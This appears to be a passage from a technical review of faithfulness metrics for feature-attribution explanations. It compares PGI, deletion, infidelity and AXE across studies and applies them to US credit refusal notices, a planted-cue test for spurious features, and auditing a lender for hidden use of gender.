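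Inter-method reliability is the least convincing of the three. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats it as desirable because the model is the same whichever explainer is used. But if a prediction is fragile, removing almost any pixels will lower its probability, so every explainer, even a random one, will score well on that image. The correlation would then be high because of the images, whatever the quality of the explanations.

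### How far metrics agree

Internal consistency has attracted the most follow-up work. Barr and colleagues used PGI, the ablation curve and the bottleneck distance to rank 13 kinds of explanation on five tabular datasets. Three explainers with four baselines each produced 12 of these, and the other was random numbers. From the correlations between the metrics' rankings, they concluded that there was "little consensus" about which explanations were faithful. Changing the correlation formula made little difference.

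PGI and the ablation curve ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. Only four of the bottleneck distance's 15 top-three explanations were also in theirs. The disagreement at the top of the rankings is therefore between two perturbation metrics and one that measures only how similar a set of explanations is to the others. Barr and colleagues also report discrepancies between PGI and the ablation curve, which presumably occur further down the rankings. Agreement at the top also doesn't guarantee that these two metrics detect the same faults, since only one of them detected the shuffling.

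A much larger comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement. It applied 17 metrics to 13 explainers on eight datasets of scanned documents. Of its four models, two used only the text, one used the text and layout, and one used the text, layout and image. Five of the faithfulness metrics ranked the explainers similarly. These included sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the average fall in output as features are removed. Using random sets of 20%, 40% or 60% of the features made little difference to faithfulness correlation or Sensitivity-n.

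Two other metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, were of no use in this setting. They barely distinguished between explainers, so they could hardly agree with the other metrics. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features are perturbed in order, and 0 otherwise. Slight noise is enough to break the pattern, so the score was 0 most of the time. Infidelity was almost identical for all the explainers except the two based on attention weights.

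The agreement among the other metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because Saifullah and colleagues used the same feature groups and replacement values for every metric that replaces features. Infidelity, the only faithfulness metric that added noise instead, was one of the two that disagreed with the rest. The explainers that needed a baseline generally used the same replacement values too. Occlusion, which scored best overall on faithfulness, computes importances by replacing parts of the input and recording the change in output. As with the gradient on HELOC, the explainer and the metrics share a procedure.

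Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average. Their faithfulness estimate, a metric Tomsett and colleagues had tested on images, is the correlation between importances and changes in output. Their other metric, selectivity, is a deletion test. The table shows average scores for moderately accurate models (F1 scores of 70–75%) on cases that all the models classified correctly.

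| Explainer | Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | Selectivity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 |

The explainers' scores differ enormously on the first metric but hardly at all on the second. Pereira and colleagues attribute feature ablation's high score to the perturbation logic it shares with the metric. If both used the same replacement values, the correlation would be exactly 1 by definition. LIME's low score may also be partly a matter of definition, because the researchers ran it with Gaussian noise, which makes it estimate slopes.

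That doesn't mean selectivity is the better metric, because it may be either fairer to the three explainers or too insensitive to tell them apart. The study included no random explanations, so there is no way to know whether 0.49 is a good score. If random rankings also scored about 0.49, the metric would not be measuring anything useful here.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 explainers on images, using nine metrics that covered faithfulness, localization and sensitivity to the predicted class. A version of Integrated Gradients that averages over several random-noise baselines came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. Different metrics can therefore rank the same explainer first, but this result is little evidence of whether they would rank the other 14 similarly.

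The same study shows why damage tests need known cases. Some recent explainers use an image generator to construct a baseline for each picture. When Kavak and Wachinger shuffled these baselines among the pictures, the deletion scores improved in every setting. They concluded that matching baselines to pictures had never helped. Someone convinced that matching helps could have concluded instead that the deletion metric was faulty. When PGI did not fall in the test by Barr and colleagues, they could conclude that the metric was at fault because they already knew that their shuffled explanations were worse.

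## Choosing a metric for a use and reporting it

Metrics often rank the same explanations in different orders, so an evaluator has to choose which metric to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what people will use the explanation for. A reader can take a list of importances as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the few features that the prediction depends on. Each metric tests one of these readings, and an explanation can be accurate under one but not another.

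Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for at least one model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. PGI with small noise and the deletion test are rank-non-equivalent because they rank the loan applicant's two explanations in opposite orders. One example is enough, so the label doesn't show how often two metrics conflict in practice.

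### Three choices behind a metric

To build a metric, someone has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results into one score. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form, including these four:

| Metric | Comparison inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | Copies with noise on the top-k features, for a range of k | Large change in output, in either direction | Average |
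| PGU | Copies with noise on all the other features | Small change in output | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | One copy without the selected features | Large fall in output | None needed |
| Faithfulness correlation | Copies with random sets of n features replaced | Fall in output that tracks the set's total importance | Correlation |

Suppose an evaluator computes PGI with k = 2 for the loan applicant's coefficient explanation. One comparison might add 0.05 to feature 1 and subtract 0.10 from feature 2. The model's score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so this comparison contributes a change of 0.10, and averaging over many random draws gives the PGI of 0.080. Changing the noise width or the range of k changes the comparisons, so two studies that both report "PGI" may have run different tests.

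Shanklin and colleagues require the middle step to use the model's output for the original input, the altered input or both. They don't discuss agreement metrics, but this condition excludes any comparison with a fixed reference, because computing a rank correlation between the explanation and the reference doesn't require running the model. This is a good reason to keep human annotations out of a faithfulness score. It is a weaker reason to exclude a linear model's coefficients, which are facts about the model and favour the same ranking as PGI with small noise.

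Shanklin and colleagues conclude from the eight rewritten metrics that researchers agree on the standard of accuracy, which is the model's behaviour, but disagree about which claim to test against it. They contrast this with disputes about concepts such as fairness, where people disagree about the standard itself, and with measurement error, where people agree on the quantity but measure it imperfectly. Their conclusion is partly a result of their selection, because they included only metrics that judge explanations by the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject this standard.

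### The notices that US lenders must send

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to the notices of principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. It does not require any one method of selecting them, but gives two examples. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

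The case study examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed the following steps:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group closely related features, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
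3. Take the difference between the applicant's and the reference's log odds of default, and divide it among the factors using Shapley values, with the reference as the baseline.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Step 2 can change the notice. In an example with simulated credit-card data, one applicant had an 85.8% predicted chance of default. With the features kept separate, the two largest shares went to the number of accounts 30 days late (31.3%) and the amount past due (28.9%), just ahead of the length of the credit history (26.5%). A notice with two reasons would have mentioned late payment twice. After grouping, late payment accounted for 75.7% and credit history came second with 30.2%. (Debt balances had a negative share.)

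Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, one of the CFPB's examples uses people who only just passed, and Congress also meant the notices to show applicants where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a profile at the 75th percentile of every feature, whose predicted chance of default is only 1.6%. The approval threshold is 25%, and another of their applicants had a predicted chance of 29.4%. In log odds, that applicant is at −0.88, the threshold at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. The procedure divides up the whole difference between the applicant and the reference, but only about 7% of that difference lies between the applicant and the threshold.

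The choice of reference can completely change the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose the lender in the loan example requires a score of 1.0 and so refuses the applicant who scored 0.70. If the features are independent and normally distributed, people who score 1.0 get an average of 0.58 from feature 1, while this applicant gets 0.08. The table shows how far the applicant is above or below each reference.

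| Reference | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Average of those who just passed | −0.50 | −0.21 | 0.52 | −0.11 |

Only feature 4 counts against this application when it is compared with all applicants, but when it is compared with people who just passed, feature 1 counts against it most and feature 4 comes third. Each row follows one of the CFPB's examples, so the rules support a reference near the pass mark but don't require it.

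Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

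Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work, because two factors both score zero when either is enough to trigger a penalty. In this example, the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, which the CFPB's guidance allows. The choice of ranking method matters when there are more serious factors than the notice can list.

A group's Shapley value also doesn't show which feature in the group is responsible. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a large share for a group of credit-card features, where the applicant's problem could be high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

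### Searching for a better metric, or giving up on some

Rawal and colleagues would rather have a better general metric than choose a different one for each use. They point out that shared benchmarks such as ImageNet drove progress elsewhere in AI. They propose principles that every metric for these explanations should meet, and offer AXE as a metric that meets them.

AXE also fits the three-part scheme. Its comparison inputs are real cases that resemble the original on the named features, a favourable response is the same output, and the score is the share of matches or a majority vote. It therefore tests another specific claim, that cases alike on these features get the same prediction. This test is useful to someone who wants to anticipate the model's decisions, but it cannot determine whether the model uses gender or instead uses a title that always matches it.

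General principles can still rule out some metrics for every use. A score that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, for example, can't test a claim about the model. The ban on off-manifold inputs is harder to defend as a universal rule, as the typing-error example showed.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) concluded in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. They tested metrics on decision trees, whose structure gave them explanations they regarded as perfect. Across two experiments on public datasets of 52,000 images each, even the best metric was 30% away from the score a perfect explanation should get.

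How damaging this is depends on what counts as a perfect explanation of a tree. A tree may check a feature and then reach the same prediction whatever the result. A list of the features checked would include that feature, while a perturbation metric would correctly show that it had no effect. Still, Shanklin and colleagues' approach doesn't resolve the concern about reliability. A metric can test the right claim and be too noisy or too easily distorted to use, so an evaluator needs to decide which claim to test first and then check that the metric can detect errors in it.

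### A procedure for choosing and reporting

The following steps combine these arguments with the failures described in earlier sections:

1. Write down the claim that users will take from the explanation, including whether signs and sizes matter.
2. Choose a reference or perturbation that tests this claim, before looking at any scores.
3. Score random explanations and deliberately damaged ones alongside the real ones. The damage should match the claim. If signs matter, flip some of them, and if each explanation is supposed to fit its own case, swap explanations between cases.
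4. Vary the settings that have no single correct value, such as k, the noise width and the replacement values.
5. Report every result, including the settings under which a different explainer won.

If the metric fails at step 3, the evaluator should go back to step 2. The table gives a starting point for the first two steps.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Small changes in this feature change the output at this rate | Gradient or coefficients as the reference; infidelity with small noise |
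| This feature's value moved the output away from a typical case | Contributions as the reference; replacing features by the typical case's values |
| The prediction depends on these features | Comprehensiveness |
| These features are enough for the prediction | Sufficiency |
| Cases alike on these features get the same output | AXE |
| People will find the explanation sensible | Agreement with human annotations |

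Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026. They offer it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, and no research community has adopted it as a standard.

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the display processes the importances; the baseline |
| The method | How the explainer represents missing features or perturbs them; its path or sampling scheme; its mathematical guarantees; the number of samples, random seeds and approximation error |
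| The evidence | Whether the explanation changes when the model has random weights or learns from shuffled labels; at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric; known failures that may apply |

The checklist would have prevented some of the confusion over baselines in OpenXAI's results. But it requires too little information about the metric, as Sarpong and Commey's own example shows. They fill in the checklist for a version of SHAP on a credit-risk model and report an infidelity of 0.012 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. This form of infidelity is computed as if importances were rates, but SHAP returns contributions. They also give nothing to compare the 0.012 with. In the loan example, the contribution explanation happens to get the same score at this noise level, and an all-zero explanation would get a slightly better one, 0.011.

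None of the ten items covers the claim that the metric tests, the scores of random or damaged explanations, or the results under other settings. An evaluator should add all three. Sarpong and Commey recommend elsewhere in the paper using several different metrics and reporting where their results conflict. This is good advice as long as the metrics test claims that somebody intends to make.

### A refused applicant

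A refusal notice claims that the factors it names put the applicant below the standard for approval. To test this, the evaluator can replace the applicant's values for those factors with the averages for people who narrowly passed, and measure how far the score rises. For the applicant who scored 0.70, replacing features 1 and 2 raises the score to 1.41, above the 1.0 required for approval. Replacing two features chosen at random would raise it by only 0.15 on average. A notice based on the average of all applicants would name only feature 4, and replacing that feature raises the score to 0.81, still too low for approval.

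The ranking has to use signs, because ranking by size alone would put feature 3 first even though it helped the applicant. PGI is therefore a poor choice here.

For a linear model, this test necessarily favours reasons that the lender chose using the same reference. It is more informative for models with interactions, where the evaluator should replace the factors both separately and together. The evaluator should also vary the grouping and the range of scores that counts as "just passed", then report how often the reasons change.

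When an applicant asks what to do next, the lender needs to test a different claim. Nair and colleagues describe looking for the smallest change that would lead to approval, limited if necessary to features the applicant can alter. Here, raising feature 1 by 0.375 standard deviations would be enough. The lender can check this by running the model on the changed application.

### A developer looking for a spurious cue

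A developer who suspects that a model relies on something irrelevant needs an explainer that will expose it. Sarpong and Commey recommend a test by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which the developer plants a cue and checks whether the explainer finds it. For the diabetes model, it could work like this:

1. Add a meaningless column to the training data and make it match the diagnosis in most cases.
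2. Train a model on this data.
3. Change only the planted column in some test cases and confirm that the predictions change.
4. Run each explainer and count how often it ranks the planted column first.
5. Repeat with a model trained on a column of random values, where a good explainer should rank the column low.

Step 3 addresses the usual objection to synthetic data, that the model may not have learned the intended rule. With eight real features and one planted one, a random explainer would rank the planted column first in 11% of cases, which is the baseline for comparison. The result applies only to similar cues. An explainer that finds one obvious column may still miss a cue that combines two features, so the developer should plant the kind of cue they suspect.

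The developer can then run the best explainer on the real model. If the explainer points to the patient's record number, the developer can, as a final check, give some patients a number in the other clinic's format and see whether their predictions change.

### An auditor who suspects hidden use of a protected feature

An auditor can't assume that the lender is cooperating. A lender could choose whichever explainer and settings make its model look harmless, or alter the model so that LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to a decoy feature instead of the one it relies on. The auditor should therefore choose the explainer, the metric and the settings before seeing any results.

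The exact claim matters under US law. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a rule that took effect in July 2026 removed liability under Regulation B for policies that merely have unequal effects. But adopting neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic still counts as intentional discrimination by a lender, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). Possible proxies can look ordinary. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning about rent and employment records.

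AXE is a reasonable first test because it works despite this kind of disguise. The auditor can compare the score for an explanation that names gender with the scores for the lender's explanation and for random explanations, and with the share of cases that get the more common decision. A high score for the gender explanation is only a warning sign, though.

To find out whether the model uses gender itself, the auditor can change the recorded gender on real applications and nothing else. If decisions change, the model uses gender. If they don't, it may still use gender, since someone could have built it to recognise altered records and ignore gender in them. Comparing real applicants who differ in gender but are nearly identical otherwise avoids this problem, provided the data contain enough such pairs.

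If the model has no gender column, no explanation can assign importance to gender, so the auditor has to look for proxies. The auditor can test whether the features that most affect the model's output also predict gender, then replace those features and see which decisions change. This can show that the model relies on a proxy for gender. To find out whether the lender chose that proxy to stand in for gender, the auditor would need other evidence, such as internal documents.
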